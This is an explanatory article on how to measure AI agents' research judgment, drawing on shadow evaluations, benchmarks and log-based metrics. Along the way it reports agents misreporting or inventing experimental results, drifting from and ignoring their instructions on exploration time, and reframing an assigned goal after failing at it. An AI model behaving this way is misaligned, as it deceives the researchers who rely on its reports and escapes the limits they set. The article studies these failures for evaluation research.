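# Methods for measuring research judgment in AI agent trajectories

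## What research judgment is and why results alone do not measure it

Research judgment is the ability to choose questions and experiments well, interpret the results correctly, and decide when to continue, change course or stop. Many researchers call it research taste. People who hire scientists or fund laboratories assess it mostly by looking back over years of work. Assessing it has become a technical problem because language models can now run fairly long research projects with little help, and newer models replace them long before they have years of work to assess.

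Suppose a laboratory wants to know which change to the training data would most improve a small language model's arithmetic. It gives the question to an agent, a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to decide what to do next. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory, instructions and sometimes subagents that can do parts of the work. The agent has a week and 40 hours on a GPU, the kind of processor used to train such models. By the end of the week, it has read a dozen papers, trained nineteen small models, dropped two ideas and written a report. The full record of its reasoning, commands, outputs and files is called its trajectory, or log.

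### The decisions inside a project

Most of the log is routine, but some of it shows judgment. The agent chose a problem when it narrowed the broad question to whether training examples should show their working. It designed experiments, which meant deciding what to compare and how large a difference would count. It interpreted results, for instance when it decided whether a two-point gain was an effect or noise. Several times it also had to decide whether to continue with a direction (an approach that takes several experiments to pursue), pivot to another, or stop. A decision point is a moment at which the agent could reasonably have taken a different next step. Later decisions depend on earlier ones, so an agent that misreads a result may then reason logically from that misreading and pivot away from the right answer.

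Researchers differ on what research judgment includes. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) restricts taste to judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome, an idea it credits to a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming. This definition excludes interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes interpretation, along with picking problems and designing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, with choosing what to read, and stops at choosing methods, so it excludes knowing when to give up.

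*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt with a different notion of research taste, as a subjective and lasting preference. The prompt's model is Geoffrey Hinton, who believed that AI should learn from the way the brain works and spent years on deep learning before others recognized it. The prompt tells the agent to adopt a taste of this kind and set a policy that will preserve it through the next failed experiment. An agent that keeps its direction after three failures, when the evidence has turned against it, can therefore show good taste by this notion but poor judgment by one based on the quality of its decisions. Hinton turned out to be right, but we hear less about researchers who persisted as long with a wrong idea. Scoring agents requires the notion based on decision quality, because a preference has no right answer to compare it with.

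OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy from the research institute Epoch AI to sort the activity of the company's agents into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Judgment makes up most of the decide phase, which covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It is also part of designing and analyzing experiments. Building and running are closer to what people mean by implementation.

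### Why the measurement is wanted

Agents already do much of the implementation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 follow-up report with the same main title, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial...* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

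Much less of the work of choosing what to research has moved to agents. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the agents inside four frontier laboratories in February and March 2026. According to Kanke's summary, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This does not establish that none of them did, and the assessment predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September.

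Agents may have begun contributing more to research ideas since then. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the first training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited every core idea to people, whereas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Others at the company complained that agents still lack research taste, and one had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last. These accounts are recollections of who thought of what, from people with a stake in the answer, so a laboratory deciding how much of its research agenda to delegate would want firmer evidence.

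Forecasters also want to measure research judgment, because computing time for experiments is scarce. A researcher who chooses experiments twice as well can make the same progress with half the computing time, so better judgment has the same effect as extra hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of the trend in research taste into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI development. This raised the model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improving research taste is enough by itself to keep progress accelerating, from 51% to 88%. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive, and it assumes both that their eight tasks represent frontier research and that a recent trend continues. The dates therefore deserve little weight, but a shift of about a year and a half from changing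 one input is a good reason to measure that input carefully.

### Two agents and a bug

The obvious way to measure research judgment, giving several agents the same task and comparing their results, can favor an agent that chose a worse approach. Suppose the small model in the arithmetic project starts with 40% of the test problems right. One agent decides to train it on worked solutions, which would raise it to 55% if all went well. But a bug in the agent's code cuts off each training example after the first line, which removes the working, and the model ends at 41%. Another agent decides to add more short sums of the kind already in the data. This approach can reach 46% at most, but the agent codes it correctly and the model reaches 46%.

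The rival wins by five points on final score, but it would have lost by nine if the same competent programmer had implemented both agents' ideas. The score fairly reflects which agent delivered the better model that week, but it ranks the agents' choices of direction in the wrong order. Jaffe and Sherburn make this complaint about end-to-end benchmarks in general, where one agent does everything from the idea to the code, because these benchmarks entangle taste with implementation.

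Subtracting coding skill from the result would not isolate judgment, because the bug was partly a failure of judgment too. A researcher who expected about 55% and saw 41% would have suspected the code before the idea. If the agent instead wrote down that worked solutions do not help and moved on, it misread its own result.

Chance also affects results. Training the same model twice on the same data can give scores a few points apart, so a poor direction will sometimes score higher than a better one. An agent that met the answer in its own training data can also reach 55% without having chosen anything. Finally, a reader can learn very little about nineteen experiments from one score at the end of a week. An agent that found worked solutions on the second day gets the same score as one that wasted six days before finding them by chance.

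### What to score a decision against

The alternative is to score the decisions themselves, which requires a ground truth to compare each decision with. The most familiar ground truth is expert opinion. An expert can assess a proposal that is too expensive to run, judge a decision using only the information the agent had at the time, and say whether a problem matters, which no experiment will settle. TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, scores models against expert preferences. It is separate from TasteVal and rTaste.

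The weakness of comparing an agent's choices with expert opinion is that experts can be wrong about what will work. In a blind comparison by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. Other researchers then carried out the ideas in a follow-up study. Kanke reports that the models' advantage disappeared, while Zhong and colleagues report that it narrowed. Experts also disagree with each other, as Zhong and colleagues note, citing work by Cortes and Lawrence on conference reviewing. Agreement with experts therefore shows that an agent chose as informed people would have, but not whether the choice was right.

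Comparing agents' proposals with papers published later avoids relying on anyone's rating. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals from it, and compared the proposals with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The agents' ideas matched the 2026 papers about 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The measure gives more weight to rarer features. By the same measure, the human papers share only 11% to 14% of their ideas with their closest neighbours, so researchers in one field evidently pursue quite different ideas.

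Such a record shows which directions researchers took, and they choose directions for reasons of fashion, funding and available hardware as well as merit. Zhong and colleagues concede that a proposal with no counterpart in 2026 may still be a good one that nobody has tried. In their blinded expert review, the proposals without a counterpart did worst, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked. This is reasonable evidence, though it again relies on expert opinion, this time to validate the record. A model's training data may also include the later papers, but the two models whose training ended before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones, so leakage does not seem to have inflated the results.

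Running an experiment settles questions that opinion and publication records leave open. If an agent proposed worked solutions and a model trained on them reaches 55%, the direction was good on that task, whatever anyone thought of it beforehand. But it is difficult to turn results into scores for judgment. Kanke had agents set a threshold in advance for each experiment they proposed. For one source paper, they proposed four experiments testing whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three proposals set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed; the fourth set it at 8 and failed. Three reviewing models rated all four results as support for the hypothesis, so counting passes would have recorded one finding as three successes and a failure. An experiment can also fail its threshold and still be well worth running because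 it rules something out.

A second limit of results is that they exist only for experiments somebody ran. To judge whether the rival agent was wrong to add short sums, an evaluator also has to try worked solutions, with correct code. To judge whether a pivot came too early, she has to pursue the abandoned direction further than the agent did. These extra experiments soon take a lot of time and compute.

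A designer can supply the missing comparisons by building the answer into the environment. She might generate artificial data in which only one of ten possible changes has any effect, and set the size of that effect herself. She then knows the best direction before the agent starts, and she can work out how much evidence would justify dropping each of the other nine. She can also judge the agent's decision to stop. But the environment is less like real research, where nobody has guaranteed that the answer is among the options. An agent that recognises a constructed puzzle may just look for the planted effect. And because the designer picked the problem, the environment does not test whether the agent would have picked a good one.

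### Reliability, validity and cost

A measurement can go wrong in two ways, whatever ground truth it uses. One is low reliability, which means that it gives different answers when repeated with new runs of the same agent, new tasks or new raters. If the agent with the bug started the week again, it might write correct code and finish at 55%, and a ranking that changes on a second attempt is unreliable. The usual remedy is to repeat the measurement and average the results. Kanke ran each combination of model, paper and working arrangement only once, and lists as a limitation that the study therefore can't show how much a second run would change a result.

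Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is named after rather than something else. For example, OpenAI says in its September report that the amount of code its research teams generate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. A count of lines is highly reliable, since two people will get the same total, but it would be close to worthless as a measure of research judgment. Matching proposals against later papers has a subtler version of this problem, because a high score could reflect either good judgment or just conventional thinking.

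Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity. All the labels in Kanke's study come from language models, and two of the three auditing models were also among those under evaluation. Models with similar training could share a blind spot and all approve an experiment that a human specialist would reject. Researchers can check validity by comparing such labels with human ones, or by comparing the rankings that different methods give the same agents. A valid comparison of two agents still requires a reliable measurement, since otherwise the difference between them may be noise.

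The available compute limits how much an evaluator can test. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model six attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to 40 GPU hours per attempt, or up to 1,920 GPU hours per model. Kanke limited each experiment to 45 minutes on one GPU. This made it feasible to attempt all 415 experiments the agents proposed, but it excluded any direction that would need a week of training to show promise.

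## Expert grading and log reading in shadow evaluations

AI conferences already ask researchers to grade finished papers without knowing who wrote them. Several developers have submitted papers by AI systems to this blind peer review and announced the acceptances. An acceptance is weak evidence of research judgment because it depends heavily on chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many reviewers also know little about the exact question a paper addresses, and NeurIPS does not ask them to check every line.

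Developers also choose which results to announce, and because a system can generate papers cheaply, they can submit many and mention only the successes. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, got one of three papers past the reviewers of a 2025 workshop. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, so about two of three average submissions would have been accepted. Another system, Carl, did better, with three of four papers accepted. But people had contributed to Carl's papers to varying degrees, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), so it is hard to know whose judgment the reviewers approved.

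Kirgis and colleagues propose a different use of experts, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training. An author of that paper, who has spent months on the same question and can judge the work in detail, grades what the agent produces. The evaluators then read the agent's log to find out how it arrived at its own paper.

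### Two questions and six days

The team ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute supplied the first question, which was about language models' "personas", or stable patterns of behavior. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that a researcher can measure and control by changing the model's weights, and whether those traits affected some behavior the agent had not trained for.

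Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied the other question, about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data from examples given with the query. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, and to explain why the alarm works on this kind of model in particular.

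The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Each agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credit, and a Linux machine with web access. It could check its remaining money and time at any time. It could also send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools.

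The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts that their own reviewing subagents had graded "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth day to see the best they could do. The team also worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper, but gave no advice specific to either research question.

### The reviewers' verdicts

Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

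| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa couldn't see what problem the Personas paper solved, since the paper's own main result was that changing weights works no better than an existing method of steering a model. He also objected that the agent gave no principled reason for choosing its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal could, which he called "proof by example".

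Both reviewers found the papers very hard to read but saw some value in the work. The literature reviews impressed them, and Nguyen praised how openly the TabPFN paper discussed its limitations. Africa picked out one result that surprised him. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful responses can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training only on the style of such responses did not.

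### Where the fault lay

A score of 1 or 2 doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. The agent may have had bad ideas, written faulty code, tested good ideas badly, or done decent work and described it badly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs to find out.

Engineering does not seem to have been the main problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of what broke, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nguyen did question one piece of coding. The agent wrote its own version of a rival detector even though the original code was public, so its claim to have beaten that detector is hard to trust.

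The initial ideas were also reasonable. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches to the problem. The team thought the agents went wrong in how they tested these hypotheses and how quickly they dropped them. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small dataset that it had picked by hand or generated, and gave up on it when the test failed. It then did the same with a less ambitious hypothesis. Such tests are underpowered, meaning they can easily miss a real effect. An agent that works down even an excellent list of ideas in this way will tend to end up with the weakest.

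The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. After five hours, it committed to the one method it had tried, which had given some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. It had also hoped to show that traits carry over to behavior it had not trained for, but dropped that claim after one early test found no such effect. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. According to Kirgis and colleagues, 110 hours remained before the original deadline, and the agent never revised its approach in that time.

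These numbers do not prove that the agents were wrong to abandon their hypotheses. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the internal signals the TabPFN agent tested don't work. If so, the agent was right about those signals but wrong to conclude that no others could succeed. In the Personas case, Africa thought the agent failed to produce harmful behavior largely because its training sets were small and poorly justified, so that agent probably did give up too early. Both decisions appear in the log as a quick rejection after a failed test, and it took someone who knew the subject to tell them apart. Kirgis and colleagues do not report rerunning any abandoned hypothesis with a stronger test, so even the Personas verdict is only an expert's opinion.

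### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues sort the agents' failures into five groups. One is poor judgment about the standard for publishable research, which includes the weak data, the early commitments, and the agents' willingness to present a negative result from a small test as a substantial finding.

The team lists uncreative responses to flaws in the research design separately because the agents had plenty of ideas at the start. They ran short after unfavorable results and reviews, when they needed to redesign a test or see the question differently. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one.

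The agents were also poor at abandoning a bad idea and returning to exploration, which a researcher can do even without a new idea. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither started the project over. When its detectors failed, the TabPFN agent changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could exist. Either agent could have given the question to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts. The logs show that both used subagents routinely, but seldom for this purpose. The Personas agent did take one late risk, spending nine hours of its extra day testing a new method, which failed decisively.

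The agents also used their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000 ($1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World). One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The team suspects that agents learn from human writing how long research takes and do not realize they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

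The remaining failure mode is instruction drift, in which an agent follows its instructions less and less as a run goes on. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected from NeurIPS without review. Only one agent used its single credit for refine.ink, the best of the outside reviewing tools. The agents also acknowledged the rules on exploration time and later ignored them, though one rule, which barred them from starting to write for 48 hours, had a loophole that let them start earlier if a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

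This kind of drift looks more like a memory problem than bad judgment. The team attributes it to long runs compressing earlier material to make room for new material. The drift still lowers a grade given to the whole paper, as bad prose does.

On interpreting results, one part of research judgment, the logs reflect better on the agents than the grades do. When a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, which would have made its paper more attractive, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The team found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented data to get a better grade. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned its own main claim.

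### The agents' reviews of their own work

Each agent had access throughout to a critic, the subagent that saw only the PDF. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, that critic never recommended acceptance.

The critic often raised the same objections as the experts. Africa thought the five traits looked hand-picked, and the critic called them the friendliest possible case. Africa suspected that the measure of each trait was circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. The critic asked how a fixed list of words could distinguish verbosity from a change of topic. It also made Nguyen's central complaint, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that TabPFN's internals were useless.

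The experts treated these flaws as fatal, while the critic listed them among many small ones and mostly gave a verdict of "Weak Reject". The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers no longer overclaimed but contributed little. The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts when every other reviewer was much less positive. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate study that used the same tool, lists as a limitation that the tool's verdicts cannot be trusted on their own.

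Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to recognize good research but not produce it. They acknowledge that they can't establish this, because both papers it judged were bad and a critic that rejected everything would have done as well. Testing whether the model can recognize quality would require giving it good papers too, and the two human papers would be an obvious place to start.

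### A second model on the TabPFN question

In case OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the team gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It used the "ultra" setting, in which the model coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

The new agent also ran underpowered experiments, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. But it found and used a dataset in which the data had changed naturally, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

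It did the opposite with its budget, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the time trying different hypotheses, and started scaling up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing.

Kirgis and colleagues say that this run reproduced nearly every failure mode, which somewhat overstates the match. They count both stopping with most of the money left and running out in two days as poor resource awareness, but these are opposite mistakes. Sol also kept exploring for too long, whereas the Personas agent settled early. The published reviews by outside authors cover only the two Opus papers, so the comparison also depends on the team's own reading. The rerun makes it unlikely that a quirk of OpenClaw caused the whole failure, but it is weaker evidence that agents in general fail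 in these five ways.

### Objections to the design

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. They may have marked down an agent for taking a different route. Africa's review contains a hint of this. In an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complains that the agent's paper misses the point of his own. Stephan Rabanser, one of the evaluation team's five core members, was also a coauthor of the original TabPFN paper.

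The team replies that the papers were too poor for bias to have changed the verdict, and invites other experts to judge. The specific criticisms support this reply. For example, a reader can see that six failures don't prove something is impossible without preferring Nguyen's approach. This kind of reviewer is also useful because forecasts of faster AI progress often assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and decide whether the results are useful. Here, the reviewer is the researcher who would have handed over the project.

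Other critics have blamed the scaffold. Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, said that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Nature*. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay said that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may belong to the scaffold as much as to the model. The OpenClaw bug also forced the team's software to restart the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

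Kirgis and colleagues answer that the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in restarts, and that the Codex run failed too. After pilot runs, they had also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the underlying problems. OpenClaw had worked well enough in an earlier project by the same group, where an older Claude model used it to build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store for about $1,000, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

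These replies make it hard to blame the scaffold for everything, but Lu may still be right that a stricter scaffold would produce better papers. That improvement might not count as better judgment by the model, though. If a scaffold forces an agent to test three methods before choosing, the person who wrote the rule has made part of the decision.

The objection that agents could not abstain is harder to answer. They had to deliver a paper, and the TabPFN question asked for a working detector whose success depended on features of that model. An agent that honestly found nothing could only write up the failure, which was not what the question asked for. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this may have encouraged the negative-results paper, though they think a human researcher would have changed course while there was still time. The design therefore gives poor evidence about how well agents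 decide whether to stop a project, which matters a great deal in research. An agent that knew after two days that its project was not worth publishing could get no credit for saying so.

The choice of questions also limits the result. Both questions came from papers aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on incremental work that takes less imagination. The team made only five runs, including two pilots and the rerun, which is too few to estimate how often agents fail. Huxiu reports that Kapoor told *Nature* the study also left out research taste in the sense of deciding which question to study. The original authors had already chosen the questions.

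### Who reads the logs

Log reading gives evaluators a lot of discretion. They have to decide whether five hours of exploration was too little or a caveat was an evasion, and their expectations can influence these decisions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and they admit that they may have noticed failures more readily when they expected them. Software can't remove this problem, because the tools for inspecting logs at scale also make mistakes, as Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*.

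As a partial safeguard, before the experiments the team surveyed twelve collaborators who knew the scaffold but not the research questions. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, though one respondent gave 95%. The median was 60% for a more moderate standard, such as impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper.

Several of their predictions were wrong. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about specific events expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, and seven expected selective reporting of results. The team found no sign of either. But seven of the twelve had predicted a failure from a lack of creativity and judgment, which is the study's main diagnosis and the finding that depends most on interpretation. The survey did not include the five core members, who designed the study and led the log analysis.

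The coauthors could not agree on the diagnosis. Suppose an agent responds to a damning review by adding three caveats. It may have lacked the creativity to think of a better experiment, or the judgment to see that the objection was fatal. Or it may have been so committed to its first framing that it never considered another, which some coauthors call epistemic lock-in. The log is consistent with all three explanations, and the grades don't help much in choosing between them. Africa's highest mark for the Personas paper was for originality, which fits badly with a simple lack of creativity.

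Giving a fresh copy of the model the same data but none of the history could help show whether lock-in or a lack of creativity was the problem. If the copy proposed a better next step, lock-in would be the likelier explanation. If it saw that the objection was fatal but had nothing better to propose, a lack of creativity would be likelier. The agents could restart this way themselves, but they did so too rarely to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

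The team also released its expert reviews, survey responses, code repositories and logs so that readers can check its interpretation. It withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original TabPFN paper was still unpublished in August. Outsiders could therefore check the five hours of exploration in the Personas run, but not the six approaches rejected in 14 hours in the TabPFN run. For future studies, Kapoor and Narayanan would like to add "adversarial collaborators", researchers who disagree with them, to the core team.

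### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. In August, Kapoor said that tests of better models were under way. No results seem to have been published by early November 2026, nor any shadow evaluation of GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models. The team will also need new questions, because the original Personas paper is now public and an agent with web access could read it.

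Related tests suggest that newer models still do poorly at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test measures gains directly and uses no reviewer, so a reviewer's attachment to a favorite approach can't explain the low score.

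*Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (Le Fil IA, 2026) describes Into the Unknown, a benchmark that tested nine agents on open questions from US national laboratories. None of the 135 submissions reportedly met all the experts' requirements, although GPT-6 Astra did best. The article also reports that 114 of the papers failed an integrity check and that several agents claimed to have run experiments that never took place. That would contrast sharply with the honesty that Kirgis and colleagues found, but the article is a machine-written summary of another outlet's report, published without human review, and the figures need checking against the original study.

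## Counting an agent's choices from its logs

Reading logs closely takes a lot of expert time, and the readers may still disagree about why an agent failed, as in the shadow evaluations. Researchers can instead reduce each log to a few numbers, such as how many directions the agent tried and how long it stayed with each. Software can do most of this work, so researchers can compare thousands of runs. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because good and bad judgment can produce the same count.

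### From log to numbers

The evaluator starts by deciding what counts as an experiment, since most commands in a log only list files or fix small errors. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents in Kaggle competitions, where entrants try to build the most accurate model for a dataset. For Codex, one of the agents, it counted a new version only when a saved change produced a submission, and it merged neighboring versions with identical code. In one run this reduced 1,290 saved changes to 16 versions. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) instead counts one step each time an agent runs the task's validation command, so deliberating longer between experiments does not use up more steps.

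The evaluator then labels each experiment with its direction. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that displays a run as a tree and marks each path as pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each one ruled out. An evaluator who looks only at the experiments the agent ran can't tell whether it deferred an idea or ruled it out.

Suppose that the agent in the arithmetic project trained its nineteen models in three directions. It began by adding short hints to the training examples (six models, 10 GPU hours), then tried bare equations (three models, 6 hours), and finally settled on full worked solutions (ten models, 24 hours). Two of the nineteen experiments nearly duplicated earlier ones. Researchers have not agreed on standard definitions, but these would work for such a log:

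| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | Count of different direction labels | 3 |
| Spread (entropy) | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each direction's share of the experiments | 1.43 bits |
| Time to commitment | Budget used when the agent starts the direction that takes at least 90% of the rest | 16 of 40 hours |
| Time to pivot | Budget spent on a direction before the agent leaves it | 10 hours, then 6 |
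| Pivot rate | Pivots ÷ transitions between consecutive experiments | 2 of 18 |
| Budget share | Cost of a direction ÷ total cost | 25%, 15%, 60% |
| Repeat rate | Near-duplicates of earlier experiments ÷ all experiments | 2 of 19 |

These values depend heavily on the labels. If the evaluator treats hints and equations as one direction, the agent has two directions instead of three, one pivot instead of two, and a spread of 1.00 bits instead of 1.43.

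Budget shares depend on which resources the evaluator counts. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) separates the resources used to run tools from those used for messages between agents and for structural changes, such as starting a new agent. An evaluator who counts only GPU time would overlook a direction that the agent explored mainly through discussion among its subagents.

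Some repeats are useful checks. Yan and colleagues found that people reran unchanged code to check a result roughly ten times as often as the agents did. An agent with a repeat rate of zero may be efficient or may never check its results.

### Diversity of early ideas

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such measures, and it concerns spread. It analyzed 11,000 trajectories from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. Six language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama Maverick, worked in two scaffolds, with 10 to 20 runs per task. The runs took 264,000 GPU hours.

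Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers extracted the type of model the agent planned to train in each draft, such as a convolutional network or a set of decision trees, and calculated the entropy of these types with the formula for spread above. They used the plans rather than the finished code, so a bug could not lower an agent's measured diversity.

Agents with more varied plans tended to do better. The correlation between the entropy of an agent's plans and its medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal, was 0.57. It rose to 0.72 when the researchers replaced medals with a score that also counts smaller improvements.

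Each published entropy value pools an agent's drafts across all the tasks. This is why the values run from about 2.5 to 4.5 bits, although five drafts of five different types have an entropy of only 2.3 bits. An agent that always chose one architecture for images and another for text would raise its entropy without weighing two options for the same problem. The study also counted the different architectures within each task, which avoids this difficulty. The three stronger models averaged 3.5 architectures per task and the three weaker ones 2.8.

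The scaffold affects diversity too. When o3 ran in a scaffold called AIDE, two types of model made up 70% of its drafts. In another scaffold, it took four types to make up about the same share. Evaluators therefore have to hold the scaffold fixed when comparing the diversity of drafts from models such as o3.

The correlation could also arise because stronger models both vary their plans more and write better code. To test whether diversity itself helps, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model on 22 of the tasks, ten times each in two scaffolds. The normal prompt showed the agent its earlier drafts and asked for varied solutions that progressed from simple to complex. The altered prompt instead asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts. With the altered prompt, the share of tasks on which the agent considered at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell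 from 45.5% to 38.6% in one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% in the other.

About half of this fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The restricted agents repeatedly tried to use the language model T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Diversity therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they failed to code an idea successfully, a benefit that should shrink as agents get better at coding. The altered prompt also removed the instruction to start simple, so it changed more than diversity, and the researchers concede that they can't rule out side effects of this kind.

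The experiment is good evidence that asking these agents for similar ideas hurt their results, but much weaker evidence that a more diverse agent has better judgment. An agent that knew which architecture would work could sensibly draft five versions of it.

Zou and colleagues found no benefit from diversity in a different setting. They ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, for 324 runs of 100 steps. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same software for running experiments, so they differed only in how they chose what to try. The researchers converted every version of the code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs lie close together. They defined twelve measures, including these:

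| Measure | Definition | Correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of code | Average distance of the versions from their mean | +0.094 |
| Reach | Largest distance from the starting code | +0.115 |
| Uniqueness | Clusters of similar versions ÷ valid steps | +0.012 |
| Effective dimension | (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal axis | −0.140 |
| First improvement | First step that beats the starting code | −0.291 |
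| Late gain | Share of the improvement made in the second half | −0.042 |
| Token cost | Text the models read and wrote | −0.005 |

Uniqueness, the closest of these measures to a count of directions, had almost no relation to success. Effective dimension is low when an agent keeps moving along a few lines, so its negative correlation with success suggests that focused agents did slightly better. Neither that result nor the one for reach would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when researchers test many measures at once.

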